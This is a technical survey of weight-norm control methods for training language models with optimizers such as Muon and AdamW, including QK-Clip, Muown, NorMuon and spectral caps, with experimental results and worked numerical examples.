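Cautious decay has since appeared in training recipes for small language models. *IMU-1* (2026) reports that adding it to NorMuon, a variant of Muon, lowered the training loss from 3.156 to 3.125. The ablation gives one loss per configuration, so it doesn't show whether retuned plain decay would have done as well.

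### A target other than zero

Plain decay always pulls the weights towards zero, so their actual norm depends on how hard the updates push back. Loshchilov proposed choosing the norm directly. Let N be the current norm of the weights and T the target. At each step, weight norm control applies

W ← W − k(1 − T/N)W

where k sets the strength of the pull. With a target of zero and k = ηλ, this is plain decay. With k = 0.01 and a target of 20, a norm of 25 falls to 24.95, while a norm of 16 *rises* to 16.04. Each step closes 1% of the gap. Setting k to 1 would close the whole gap at once, which fixes the norm at every step.

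AdamWN, the version for Adam, restricts when weights shrink. But as Loshchilov writes it, the rule uses one norm for the whole list of parameters, so it still shrinks all the weights it controls by the same factor.

Loshchilov tested AdamWN on the 124-million-parameter GPT-2. In the first experiment, training with AdamW at λ = 0.1 produced a final weight norm 2.415 times its starting value. AdamWN then used that ratio as its target, approaching it linearly over the first 2,500 steps, and reached a slightly lower loss.

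The difference was larger in runs of 100,000 steps on about 49 billion tokens. AdamW with λ = 0.1 and AdamWN with a target ratio of 2.0 ended with the same norm, but validation loss was 2.902 for AdamW and 2.884 for AdamWN. AdamW needed a run of 200,000 steps to reach 2.88. AdamWN was slower at first and overtook AdamW later, just as plain decay starts slower than no decay and later overtakes it.

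Loshchilov suggests that AdamW wastes computation by letting the weights grow and then shrinking them. Another possible explanation is that AdamWN keeps k at 0.01 even when the learning rate is low. The norm therefore stays near its target, and the angular step falls in proportion to the learning rate.

These experiments tried only three values of λ and one peak learning rate, so they are weak evidence that AdamWN beats well-tuned AdamW. AdamWN also replaces λ with a target norm, a pull strength and a period for reaching the target, although Loshchilov found the result was not very sensitive to the pull strength. But setting a target makes the final norm easier to predict than under AdamW.

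### A penalty above a bound

*Improving Deep Learning Optimization through Constrained Parameter Regularization* (Franke, Koehler and colleagues, 2023), published in the same month, presents a related method. The method sets an upper bound on each matrix's norm and leaves the matrix alone while its norm stays below that bound, so it never makes a matrix larger. It also applies a separate penalty to each matrix, whereas AdamW uses one λ for all of them.

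Let R be half the squared norm of a matrix, κ its bound and p its penalty, which starts at zero. Each step applies the optimizer's update and then

p ← max(0, p + R − κ)  
W ← W − pW

For a norm limit of 10, κ is 50. If R reaches 50.001, p becomes 0.001 and the matrix shrinks by 0.1%. Without the ordinary update, this would lower R to about 49.90, so p would return to zero at the next step and shrinkage would stop. If R stays above κ, p keeps growing until shrinkage brings R back down to κ.

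The rule adapts the augmented Lagrangian method, a standard way to minimize a function under a constraint. The textbook version fully minimizes the function before each change to the penalty, which is impractical for a neural network, so Franke and colleagues change the penalty at every step. They also keep the shrinkage out of Adam's running averages and do not multiply it by the learning rate.

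The result depends mainly on κ, the bound on each matrix's R. The simplest option is to use the same κ for every matrix. The other options set κ separately for each matrix, either to a multiple of R's starting value, to R's value after a chosen number of steps, or to R's value when its growth first starts to slow. The last option has no hyperparameter to tune. In one GPT-2 run, it set the bound for a matrix in the fifth layer at step 7,400.

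Franke and colleagues trained GPT-2 models with 124 and 354 million parameters for 200,000 steps with three random seeds, comparing the method with AdamW at several learning rates and values of λ. The automatic bound gave the best results. Its perplexity was 0.2 to 0.3 lower than AdamW's, and AdamW needed about 1.5 times as many steps to match it. At the loss of about 2.88 that Loshchilov reported for the smaller model, this difference in perplexity is equivalent to a reduction in loss of 0.011 to 0.017.

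The automatic bound failed with SGD on an image classifier. When Franke and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter language model, it did worse than a bound set after a chosen number of steps. The method also increased running time by up to 6% in a 1.1-billion-parameter model. Franke and colleagues expect the method to help less when a small model trains on a very large dataset, which is how developers now train many language models.

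*Ranger21* (2021), which combines several optimizer techniques, used a nonzero target before either method did. Its "norm loss" pulls the norm of a weight matrix towards 1. Among later methods, AdamC and scaled decay keep the norm roughly constant without setting a target, and others fix it exactly. Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, however, were trained with Muon and plain decay. In the 2023 experiments, the language models pretrained with a target or a bound had at most 354 million parameters and used versions of Adam, so the results are weak evidence about whether either method would improve those later runs.

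### Attention heads with very large scores

QK-Clip is a safety mechanism that works alongside plain weight decay. Moonshot AI developed it for Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters. Each attention layer has several heads, which compare a query vector from one token with a key vector from another. The attention score is the dot product of the two vectors divided by the square root of the number of entries in each. Very large scores can cause loss spikes or make training diverge.

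*Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) reports that this problem occurred more often with Muon than with AdamW. In a trial model with 53 billion parameters, the largest attention score soon passed 1,000. With normalized inputs, scores can keep growing only if the spectral norm of the query or key matrix grows. Weight decay limits these norms, but the limit is far too high to prevent this. For ordinary attention with 4,096-wide matrices, 128-dimensional heads and λ = 0.1, each spectral norm can reach 128, which permits scores of about 6 million.

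QK-Clip shrinks a head's query and key weights when its largest attention score in the current batch, S, exceeds a threshold τ. After the optimizer step, the method multiplies both sets of weights by √(τ/S). With τ = 100 and S = 121, the weights shrink by 9.1%, which would lower the largest score to 100 on the same batch. Plain decay with ηλ = 0.0001 would take about 950 steps to lower the score this much, even if the updates stopped raising it.

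In *QK-Clip* (2025), the developer Jianlin Su (苏剑林) describes several failed alternatives. Stronger decay on all weights reduced performance too much, while stronger decay or lower learning rates on the query and key weights alone did not solve the problem. Normalizing the queries and keys works for ordinary attention, but Kimi K2 stores keys in a compressed form and never fully rebuilds them when generating text, so there is no complete key to normalize.

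The first version of QK-Clip shrank every head in a layer when one score was too high. Su found that only a few heads had the problem, so the final version acts on each head separately. In Kimi K2, all heads share the part of the key that carries information about position, so QK-Clip leaves that part unchanged and applies the full factor τ/S to the matching part of the query.

During Kimi K2's run of about 220,000 steps, scores first passed the threshold of 100 at around step 7,000. After step 70,000, every head stayed below it, so the clipping stopped. The 15.5-trillion-token run had no loss spikes. The trial model's scores make it plausible that clipping prevented them, but nobody trained a second Kimi K2 without QK-Clip to test this. Su found no substantial difference in performance when small models used a threshold of only 30.

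QK-Clip adds one setting, a threshold, and a value that suits one model may not suit another. *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026) measured attention scores in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a finished model, before fine-tuning it. The largest score was about 4,800, and 26 to 28 heads exceeded 100. The maximum stayed within 1% of its initial value during fine-tuning, so clipping at 100 would have altered working heads for no benefit. The large scores came from fixed offsets that the model adds to its queries and keys, so shrinking the weights alone would not remove them.

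Other controls can work where the architecture allows them. *Controlling changes to attention logits* (2025) reports that either normalizing queries and keys or controlling the learning rates of their weights was enough to limit the largest scores. The learning-rate result differs from Su's experience at larger scale. The extra computation from QK-Clip is a minor concern. In timing tests on small models, *Musec* (2026) found that Muon with QK-Clip was the slowest method, but by less than 6%.

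### Decay for only part of a run

A developer can also apply the same decay to every weight but switch it off partway through training. In *Delayed Effects of Temporary Weight Decay in Muon Pretraining*, Arefin, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026) set the decay coefficient λ to a chosen value inside a window of steps and to zero outside it. With their learning rate of 0.01 and λ = 0.15, decay shrinks a weight of 2 to 1.997 in one step inside the window and has no effect outside it.

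The timing of the decay window affected final loss in models with 162 million, 405 million and 1.4 billion parameters. Decay during the first 10% of training gave a lower final loss than no decay or the best constant λ tested. The same amount of decay starting at 60% of training gave a higher loss than either. This is consistent with the small advantage of scaled decay, which also applies less decay late in a run.

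Longer windows helped more when the 162-million-parameter model trained for 16,000 steps, five times the compute-optimal length. The best schedule used λ = 0.15 for the first 44% of the run and reached a final loss 0.0335 lower than the best constant decay did. In shorter, compute-optimal runs, too long a window raised the loss, so 44% is not a general rule.

Arefin and colleagues then used that schedule unchanged in the 1.4-billion-parameter model. When decay stopped, the loss was 0.26 higher than in the run without decay. The model caught up only after 73% of training, so a comparison at the halfway point would have favored the run without decay. Its final loss was 0.0275 lower than that run's, and also lower than with the best constant decay.

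The benefit continued after decay stopped because the weights remained small. When the decay window closed, their norms were 12–16% of those in the run without decay, and at the end of training they were still only 60–66%. Muon's updates were therefore larger relative to the weights long after λ returned to zero.

Temporary decay adds a start and an end to the settings a developer must choose. The experiments searched over λ for the baselines but used the same peak learning rate for all the main runs. Since early decay works largely by changing the size of later steps relative to the weights, constant decay with a separately tuned learning rate might recover some of the gain.

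## What happens when row magnitudes are controlled?

Selective decay changes when or where weights shrink. Muown, a variant of Muon, instead stores the norm of each row of a weight matrix as a separate number and trains it directly, so Muon trains only the directions of the rows. Lion and colleagues designed the method after finding that the spectral norm grows in Muon-trained models because the row norms grow.

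### The spectral norm as row size times alignment

The squared spectral norm of W is the largest eigenvalue of WWᵀ, the matrix of dot products between rows. If row i has norm gᵢ, and cᵢⱼ is the cosine of the angle between rows i and j, the entries of WWᵀ are gᵢgⱼcᵢⱼ. Taking out the largest row norm, g_max, gives the formula from the first section:

‖W‖₂² = g_max² × α

where the alignment factor α is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix with entries (gᵢ/g_max)(gⱼ/g_max)cᵢⱼ.

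For the matrices in that section, this is 2 × 2 = 4 for A, whose entries are all 1, and 2 × 1 = 2 for B, whose rows are perpendicular.

Row growth changes g_max² without changing α only when all rows grow by the same factor. If only the second row of A doubles, g_max² rises from 2 to 8, but α falls from 2 to 1.25 because the row norms are no longer equal.

The alignment factor α ranges from 1 to the number of rows. A random 4,096 × 4,096 matrix whose entries have a standard deviation of 1/64 has row norms of about 1 and a spectral norm of about 2, so α is about 4. If all its rows pointed the same way, α would be 4,096 and the spectral norm would be 64, with no change in any row norm. Controlling row norms therefore keeps the spectral norm small only if the rows don't align during training.

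### Which factor grows during training

Lion and colleagues tracked both factors in a 500-million-parameter model trained with Muon on 10 billion tokens. In the attention and feed-forward matrices they examined, the largest row norm and the spectral norm rose together. The alignment factor rose briefly early on and then stayed bounded.

They then froze every row norm at its starting value, and the spectral norm no longer grew steadily. This is informative because the spectral norm could still have grown if the rows had become more aligned. Freezing was not the only difference between the runs, since the frozen run used Muown's settings, with a learning rate of 0.004, while the Muon runs used 0.002. But a higher learning rate should increase growth, which makes the result more convincing.

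The experiment doesn't show that rows are the right unit to control. Squared row norms add up to the squared Frobenius norm, so freezing every row norm also freezes the overall size of the matrix. If a whole matrix grows evenly, its largest row norm and spectral norm rise together while α stays constant, which is close to what Lion and colleagues observed.

### How Muown updates a matrix

Muown writes each row of W as a magnitude g times a direction. It represents the direction by a row of a second matrix, R, whose own norm r has no effect on W because Muown divides it out. Training starts with R = W, so the model begins exactly where it would under Muon. One step runs as follows:

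1. Recover R by multiplying each row of W by r/g.
2. Split the gradient of each row into the part along the row, which becomes the gradient for g, and the perpendicular part, which is multiplied by g/r and becomes the gradient for R.
3. Update R with Muon, using the factor 0.2√max(m, n).
4. Update the magnitudes g with Adam, using the same learning rate.
5. Measure the new row norms r of R, and rebuild each row of W as g/r times the row of R.

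Suppose a row of W is (3, 4), so its magnitude is 5 and its direction is (0.6, 0.8). If the gradient is (1, 0), its component along the row is 0.6, so lengthening the row would raise the loss. Adam therefore tends to shorten it. The rest of the gradient, (0.64, −0.48), is perpendicular to the row and goes to Muon.

The last step stops the drift. Under plain Muon, an update perpendicular to a row lengthens it, by the Pythagorean theorem, even if a longer row doesn't reduce the loss. Under Muown, the extra length goes into R and is removed by the division by r, so the row norms of W change only when Adam changes g.

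Adam suits the magnitudes because it limits the change in each one to roughly the learning rate. If the directions stay fixed and the rows are perpendicular, the largest change in any magnitude equals the spectral norm of the resulting change in W. But Muown sets no ceiling on the magnitudes. If the gradient pushed towards longer rows at every step, they would keep growing, whereas Muon with decay has the ceiling b/λ.

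All of this happens inside the optimizer, so the model's code doesn't change. Muown stores four extra numbers per row, or about 2 megabytes in a 500-million-parameter model. On four GPUs, a training step took 1.36 seconds with Muown and 1.34 with Muon when every GPU repeated the optimizer's work. When the GPUs divided that work, a step took 1.27 seconds with either optimizer.

### Why the magnitudes remain trainable

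Freezing the row magnitudes would be simpler than training them, and it gives much of the benefit. On the 500-million-parameter model, the best perplexity was 14.37 with Muon, 14.21 with frozen magnitudes, and 14.11 with magnitudes trained by Adam, so freezing alone accounted for about 60% of the improvement. Training the magnitudes using only the sign of the averaged gradient gave 14.18. The order was the same at all three learning rates.

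Differences in magnitude between rows may explain the remaining improvement. A normalization layer can cancel a change that scales every row equally, but not a change in one row relative to the others. Hägele and colleagues argue that a model needs these differences to amplify some features and damp others. The gain parameters in normalization layers provide some of this control, but a standard Transformer has far fewer of them than its matrices have rows and columns.

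### Results against Muon

The table compares the best Muown run at each size with the best Muon run, with or without decay. Muown used no decay.

| Parameters | Muown perplexity | Best Muon perplexity | Difference in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 million | 14.13 | 14.37 | 0.017 |
| 1 billion | 11.90 | 12.20 | 0.025 |
| 2.7 billion | 9.57 | 9.82 | 0.026 |

The results at 500 million parameters are averages over three random seeds, and the gap is several times the variation between seeds. The two larger sizes had one seed per setting, but Muown did better at every learning rate that both methods completed, which is stronger evidence than a single pair of runs. With a different architecture, Qwen2-0.5B, Muown's best perplexity was 14.57 and Muon's was 14.82, although Muon was slightly ahead at the lowest learning rate.

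Muown also tolerates much higher learning rates than Muon. At 500 million parameters and a learning rate of 0.004, Muown reached a perplexity of 14.13, while Muon averaged 28.37 with weight decay, with large differences between seeds, and ended at 88.15 without it. In the small models where Muon's best learning rate fell as width increased, Muown's loss stayed near its best at learning rates from about 0.001 to 0.03 at every width. At one billion and 2.7 billion parameters, Muown did best at the highest rate tested, so even higher rates might have widened its lead.

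Weight decay made little difference to Muown. In the 124-million-parameter sweep where Muon did best at λ = 0.1, no decay value gave Muown a significant gain over zero. The way Lion and colleagues combined decay with Muown may explain this. They shrank the rebuilt W and then reset g to the new row norms, which left the size of R essentially unchanged. Decay therefore reduces magnitudes that Adam can restore, but it does not make the directions turn faster. If decay helps Muon mainly by making directions turn faster, it should help Muown little.

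Muown can't handle matrices that start at zero, such as the output projections in some architectures, because a row of zeros has no direction. These matrices need a small nonzero start or have to be left out of the method. The experiments covered only dense models, which use every parameter for every token, and no run exceeded 53 billion tokens. Muown's lead over Muon with decay might shrink in longer training, where decay helps Muon more.

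Lion and colleagues also propose that Muown benefits from less noisy gradients. The noise term in their convergence bound was lower for Muown than for Muon throughout training, by a factor of up to 1.6. But the two bounds concern gradients with respect to different variables, and they acknowledge that these may not be directly comparable, so this is weak evidence that lower noise explains Muown's gains.

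### Why high learning rates do little harm

*Muown Implicitly Performs Angular Step-size Decay* (Hübler, Orvieto and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by four of Muown's five developers, offers a more direct explanation. The rows of R keep growing, and the same update turns a longer row less.

Suppose each update moves a row of R sideways by a length a. The squared norm rises by a² per step, so after t steps a row that started at norm r₀ turns by about

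a / √(r₀² + a²t)

radians per step. As t grows, this approaches 1/√t, which doesn't depend on a. A higher learning rate makes the updates longer, but it also makes the row grow faster, and eventually the two effects cancel.

For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix whose rows start at norm 1, a is 12.8η. After 10,000 steps with η = 0.002, ignoring momentum, a row turns by 0.0093 radians per step. With η = 0.004, it turns by 0.0098 radians, only 5% more. If the row hadn't grown, doubling the learning rate would have doubled the angle.

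Plain Muon without decay slows down in a similar way, but there W itself grows, which can also enlarge the layer's outputs. In Muown only R grows, and its size does not affect the layer's outputs. This account fits measurements on a 124-million-parameter model, where the angle per step fell steadily under Muown but levelled off under Muon with λ = 0.1.

If this slowing is useful, a developer could schedule it directly. Angular Muown, the method that Hübler and colleagues propose, resets every row of R to norm 1 after each step and multiplies the directional learning rate by

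κ = 1 / (1 + 0.001t)

where t counts the steps since warmup. Its factor for matrix shape, √max(1, m/n), makes a row turn by about ηκ radians whatever the matrix's dimensions. With η = 0.04, that is 2.3 degrees per step at first and 0.2 degrees after 10,000 steps.

At 124 million parameters, Angular Muown reached the same loss about 1.5 times as fast as Muown or NorMuon. The results on Qwen2-0.5B are more informative:

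| Method | Best validation loss | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Angular Muown with falling κ | 2.648 | 0.04 |
| Angular Muown with κ = 1 | 2.694 | 0.006 |
| NorMuon | 2.692 | 0.01 |

With κ fixed at 1, holding the row norms of R at 1 gave no advantage over NorMuon, which doesn't fix weight norms. An advantage appeared only when the rows also turned less over time.

The learning-rate schedule makes the size of that advantage hard to judge. These experiments generally held the base learning rate at its peak until the last 10% of the run, so κ also turned an abrupt schedule into a gradual one. Hägele and colleagues found that, with fixed weight norms, a steady linear fall in the learning rate worked much better than a long plateau followed by a short decline. A more gradual schedule for NorMuon might have narrowed the gap.

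Hübler and colleagues also trained a mixture-of-experts model with 1.1 billion parameters, 370 million of them active for each token. Angular Muown's best loss was 2.481, compared with 2.526 for Muon. This extends the approach beyond dense models, though only for Angular Muown, not the original method.

### Other ways to separate size from direction

Muown is one of several methods that treat the magnitude and direction of weights separately. These methods differ mainly in which magnitudes they train and whether the direction component can grow.

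| Method | Norm of the direction part | Trained magnitudes |
|---|---|---|
| Weight normalization | free to grow | one per row |
| Muown | free to grow | one per row |
| Angular Muown | 1 for each row | one per row |
| nGPT | 1 for each row or column | scale vectors in the architecture |
| Magnitude–direction decoupling | fixed for the whole matrix | one per row and one per column |

#### Weight normalization

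Tim Salimans and Diederik Kingma introduced weight normalization in 2016. They wrote the weights of one neuron as w = (g/‖v‖)v, where g is a trained magnitude and v is a trained vector that sets the direction. Muown uses the same formula, with a row of R as v, so Lion and colleagues' main changes are to train the directions with Muon and to separate magnitude from direction inside the optimizer. If this separation were part of the model, each GPU would have to repeat it on every forward pass.

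Hägele and colleagues note that weight normalization does not fix the norm of v or give its direction a separate learning rate. As a result, v grows and its direction changes less over time, like the rows of R.

#### nGPT

nGPT, a version of the Transformer that Ilya Loshchilov and colleagues proposed in 2024, keeps its weight vectors at length 1 and uses no weight decay. It normalizes the rows of the query, key, value and feed-forward input matrices, but the columns of the feed-forward output matrix. In both cases, the normalized vectors have the same length as the vectors that pass between layers. nGPT also normalizes those vectors, changes how each block's output joins the running sum and adds trained scale vectors.

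nGPT changes the architecture and also makes the weights unit-length, so its results can't show how much the unit-length weights contribute. Hägele and colleagues separated the two changes in a small-model experiment. nGPT as proposed beat their standard architecture, and training nGPT's architecture with their own optimizer method improved results further, more so with Muon than with Adam.

#### Magnitude–direction decoupling

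That method, magnitude–direction decoupling, works with either Adam or Muon. It writes the weight matrix as

W = diag(γ_row) Ŵ diag(γ_col)

where Ŵ has a fixed Frobenius norm, γ_row contains one gain per row, and γ_col contains one per column. After the base optimizer updates Ŵ, the method rescales Ŵ to its fixed norm. Adam updates the gains, which all start at 1. The gains add nothing that W couldn't already represent, but they let training change the size of one row or column without waiting for many individual weights to move.

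In ablations with a 181-million-parameter model trained on 25 billion tokens, Hägele and colleagues fixed the norm of each row, of each column or of the whole matrix, without trained gains. The final losses were nearly identical when each variant used its best learning rate. This weakens the case for controlling rows in particular, as Muown does, and it fits the observation that fixing all row norms also fixes the Frobenius norm.

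When the magnitudes are trained, rows seem to matter more than columns. Adding gains lowered the loss noticeably, and using both row and column gains worked best. More elaborate gains, which multiplied the weights by a higher-rank matrix, showed no initial benefit. Updating the gains directly with Adam was stable and worked nearly as well as forcing them to stay positive. An early version of the work reported loss spikes with direct updates, but these came from a bug that was later fixed.

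Another ablation suggests that one step of Muown may be unnecessary. Muown removes the part of the gradient along each row before Muon updates the directions. When Hägele and colleagues removed the corresponding part of the gradient for Ŵ, it made no measurable difference.

The method also made tuning easier in their experiments. The best learning rate for the matrices changed little as the model became wider, and it transferred to deeper models when each block's output was scaled down in proportion to depth. Omitting warmup lowered the final loss. For mixture-of-experts models with 1.2 to 6.7 billion parameters, the Muon version reached AdamW's loss with about half the compute and also beat plain Muon.

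On a small model, those comparisons tuned the learning rate for each method but kept the baselines' decay coefficient at 0.1. They then adjusted the baselines for larger models using a rule that had not been checked for Muon. The advantage over Muon may therefore be smaller than reported, especially given how much tuning λ helped constant decay in Xin's experiments.

### NorMuon: equal rows in the update

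Like Muown, NorMuon works row by row, but it changes the rows of the *update*, not those of the weights. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *NorMuon* that Muon gave some neurons much larger updates than others, even though the singular values of each update were nearly equal.

Muon's updates can have uneven row norms whenever a matrix has more rows than columns. Consider a 4 × 2 update with rows (0.995, 0), (0, 0.995), (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1). Both singular values are 1, as Muon is designed to make them, but the weights of the first two neurons move about ten times as far as those of the others. NorMuon keeps a running average of the mean squared entry in each row, divides the row by the square root of that average, and rescales the whole update. If the running averages match the current rows and the Frobenius norm stays the same, all four rows then have a norm of 0.71.

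If a full-rank momentum matrix is square or wide, exact orthogonalization gives every row a norm of 1, so row normalization would change nothing. Li and colleagues still found it useful for these matrices because the Newton–Schulz iteration only approximates orthogonalization.

NorMuon does not limit the weights themselves, so they can still grow over many equal-sized updates. Li and colleagues therefore include ordinary decoupled weight decay in the algorithm.

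NorMuon's gains over Muon are modest but fairly consistent. Li and colleagues report an 11% improvement in training efficiency at 1.1 billion parameters. Zhang and Lin (2026) ran an independent comparison in *The Row Normalization Puzzle in Muon*, with three seeds at 1.38 billion parameters and one at 6.44 billion. NorMuon lowered the test loss from 2.291 to 2.281 in the smaller model and from 2.280 to 2.267 in the larger one. Both optimizers used a decay coefficient of 0.02, which Zhang and Lin did not tune.

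They also applied NorMuon to different groups of matrices in shorter runs of the 1.38-billion-parameter model:

| Matrices with normalized updates | Test loss |
|---|---|
| None (plain Muon) | 2.3587 |
| Attention only | 2.3572 |
| Feed-forward input only | 2.3448 |
| All | 2.3442 |

This pattern is what the geometry predicts, because the attention matrices were square and the feed-forward input matrices were tall. Uneven updates may do lasting damage in tall matrices. Zhang and Lin report that the developers of Aurora, a related optimizer, found that neurons with persistently small updates can become effectively inactive.

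But equal rows are not always better. Suppose a gradient has one nonzero column, with m in the first row and 1 in each of the other m − 1 rows. Muon's update keeps these proportions, while NorMuon makes all the entries equal. With 100 rows, the cosine between NorMuon's update and the gradient is only 0.20, so most of each step does not follow the gradient. Zhang and Lin use this construction to prove that the number of steps NorMuon needs can grow in proportion to the number of rows, whereas Muon's corresponding bound does not depend on the matrix's dimensions. NorMuon was also slower on artificial problems with many unequal rows. Its success in language models must therefore depend on some property of their gradients that the worst-case theory leaves out.

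Lion and colleagues compared Muown with NorMuon in a 124-million-parameter model at eleven learning rates. Muown performed as well or better at most rates near the optimum and worked over a wider range of rates. Both approaches have done well in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model to a set loss as quickly as possible. *On the Principles Behind Neural Network Optimizers* (2026) reports that the three fastest methods all use NorMuon, and that an early version of Angular Muown led the competition's separate optimizer category in June 2026.

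## What happens when the spectral norm is controlled?

Lion and colleagues found that growing row norms raised the spectral norm under Muon, so Muown restrains the spectral norm indirectly, through the row norms. Other methods act directly on the largest singular value. The gentlest slightly shrinks the matrix along one direction, and the strictest keeps the spectral norm constant throughout training.

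### Why the largest singular value is a natural target

The spectral norm is a natural target because it is the tightest limit on how much a layer can amplify its input. Yang, Simon and Bernstein (2023), in *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning*, worked out how large it should be. They wanted the typical entry of a layer's output to stay the same size however wide the network is, and they wanted the same for the change in that entry after one training step. A vector of n entries of typical size 1 has length √n. A layer with n inputs and m outputs must therefore turn vectors of length about √n into vectors of length about √m. This gives the spectral condition:

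‖W‖₂ and ‖ΔW‖₂ should both be of order √(m/n)

where ΔW is the whole change in W at one step, including the learning rate. The target is of order 1 for a square matrix, 2 for a layer that expands 4,096 numbers to 16,384, and 1/2 for the layer that shrinks them back. The condition only fixes how the norms scale with width, so a developer still has to choose the constant in front. Yang and colleagues show that it is equivalent to μP, the method for transferring learning rates between widths. Embedding tables need a different target because their input is a single 1 among zeros, which has length 1 at any vocabulary size.

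The argument also depends on inputs aligning reasonably well with the matrix's strong directions, since otherwise the output would be far smaller than the spectral norm allows. The starting weights meet this requirement, because a random square matrix stretches a typical input by half its spectral norm at any width. For the updates, alignment is exact when the batch holds one example, because the gradient is then a product of two vectors, one of which is the input. With large pretraining batches, alignment can fade early, as it did in Kosson and colleagues' Llama runs, so the condition on updates is less certain to hold in practice.

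Muon constrains the updates but not the weights. In one test at a high learning rate of 0.2, *Musec* reports that the spectral norms in a NanoGPT model trained with Muon were 300 to 400 and oscillated widely. QK-Clip reduced the growth only in the query and key matrices. Soft Musec and SPECTRA, a method from *Enhancing LLM Training via Spectral Clipping* (2026), both clip the singular values of the updates, and they kept the norms below 10. However, clipping updates does not by itself limit the weights.

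### Spectral weight decay

Ordinary weight decay subtracts a fraction of W, and W is the gradient of half its squared Frobenius norm. In *Reflections from Spectral Norm Gradients to a New Type of Weight Decay*, Jianlin Su (2024) derived the corresponding rule for the spectral norm.

Let σ₁ be the largest singular value, and let v₁ and u₁ be its input and output directions, both of length 1. Then σ₁ = u₁ᵀWv₁. A small change in W also turns u₁ and v₁, but this has no first-order effect on σ₁. A vector of fixed length can only move at right angles to itself, and Wv₁ points along u₁, so the turn in u₁ contributes nothing. The same holds for v₁. That leaves

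dσ₁ = u₁ᵀ(dW)v₁

so the gradient of σ₁ is the matrix u₁v₁ᵀ, and the gradient of σ₁²/2 is σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ. Spectral weight decay subtracts a fraction of this single component:

W ← W − ηλσ₁u₁v₁ᵀ − ηu

The table shows one decay step on a matrix with singular values 3 and 0.5. It leaves out the ordinary update and uses an exaggerated ηλ of 0.01. The last two rows show related penalties.

| Rule | Larger value (3) | Smaller value (0.5) |
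|---|---|---|
| Uniform decay | 2.97 | 0.495 |
| Spectral weight decay | 2.97 | 0.5 |
| Selective Spectral Decay with exponent 3 | 2.73 | 0.499 |
| Nuclear-norm decay | 2.99 | 0.49 |

Selective Spectral Decay, from *S2D* (2026), is a graded version that reduces each singular value σ by an amount proportional to σⁿ, with n greater than 1, so it mainly shrinks the few largest. It is meant to prevent extreme activations, which make a model hard to compress into low-precision numbers. The nuclear-norm method, from *Spectral Weight Decay* (2026), has the same name as Su's rule but nearly the opposite effect. It subtracts the same amount from every singular value, so small ones reach zero first and the matrix loses rank.

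Su argues that shrinking only σ₁ is enough to limit a layer's output, and that shrinking every singular value may reduce the matrix's expressive capacity. The evidence is limited. In preliminary language-model runs that kept λ unchanged, Su saw what might be a slight improvement in loss and hoped it was "not an illusion".

Spectral decay is also much weaker than uniform decay at the same λ. In a random 4,096 × 4,096 matrix with a spectral norm of 2 and a Frobenius norm of 64, the top component accounts for 4/4,096, or about 0.1%, of the squared Frobenius norm, so shrinking it barely slows the growth of the overall norm. If decay helps pretraining mainly by keeping the effective learning rate up, as the GPT-2 experiments of D'Angelo and colleagues suggest, Su's rule should lose most of that benefit unless another mechanism limits the overall norm.

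### Caps and normalization

Both kinds of decay shrink the weights without setting a target for their final size. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess et al., 2025) studies rules that impose a chosen limit after every optimizer step. Suppose the limit is 2 and the singular values are 3, 2.5 and 0.5.

| Rule | Result | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral normalization | 2, 1.67, 0.33 | rescales the whole matrix |
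| Hard cap | 2, 2, 0.5 | lowers every value above the limit to the limit |
| Spectral hammer | 2, 2.5, 0.5 | lowers only the largest value |
| Stiefel projection | 2, 2, 2 | makes all values equal |

The hammer leaves this matrix with a spectral norm of 2.5, because the second singular value was also too large. Repeating the step would fix that, but the next update may raise several singular values again.

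The soft cap approximates the hard cap more cheaply. It applies two polynomials in turn to the matrix, and hence to each singular value x:

p₁(x) = x − αx³, then p₂(x) = x + αx³

The cubic terms nearly cancel, which leaves about x − 3α²x⁵. Because of the fifth power, large singular values shrink much more than small ones. Suppose the limit is 2 and one update can raise a singular value by at most 0.01. An α of about 0.0103 brings 2.01 back to 2 and lowers a singular value of 0.5 by only 0.00001. Rescaling the whole matrix to bring 2.01 back to 2 would lower the 0.5 by 0.0025, about 250 times as much.

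This works well with Muon because the largest possible growth per step is known in advance. Newhouse and colleagues prove that if the weights start within the limit, a smallest α exists that keeps them there, and they find it by solving a quartic equation. This α falls with the learning rate. Their hard cap uses a fixed approximation, whose errors can accumulate late in training when the updates become tiny. AdamW's updates have no fixed spectral norm, so the proof doesn't cover them. Newhouse and colleagues designed the hammer for AdamW, whose updates tend to concentrate in a few directions.

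Another method, a compromise between capping and decay, shrinks only the part of each singular value above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 2, and each step adds at most 0.01 to the spectral norm and then removes 10% of the excess. The norm is then pulled towards a limit of at most 2.09. That limit falls to 2 as the learning rate goes to zero, whereas the ceiling b/λ under ordinary decay stays the same.

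#### The case for changing as little as possible

The hard cap gives the matrix closest to the original in Frobenius norm among all those whose spectral norm is within the limit. Su uses this in *Beyond MuP* (2026) to argue for capping over uniform decay. For the same reduction in spectral norm, capping changes a wide matrix much less than rescaling does. Rescaling the random 4,096-wide matrix to lower its spectral norm from 2 to 1.98 changes the matrix by 0.64 in Frobenius norm. Capping changes it by about 0.02, because only about five of its singular values are above 1.98.

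Uniform decay combined with Muon can also guarantee a limit, but a low limit requires strong decay. With updates of spectral norm 1, a limit of 5 requires λ = 0.2, which Su calls extreme in a convention where 0.01 is usual. A λ of 0.01 permits a norm of up to 100. Su acknowledges that small models may never exceed 5 at that setting, but expects that a large model might. This is a reasonable argument for capping the norm as a precaution, though it doesn't show that capped models reach a lower loss.

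### How the methods compare, and what a guarantee costs

Newhouse and colleagues trained small three-layer networks with Muon to classify images, comparing seven methods: uniform decay, spectral weight decay, normalization, Stiefel projection, the hammer, and the soft and hard caps. Only normalization and the two caps came within 1% of the validation accuracy of the uniform-decay baseline, while the other constraints came within 4%. Among the methods with a preset norm limit, only the hammer exceeded it, although its norms were returning towards the target by the end of training.

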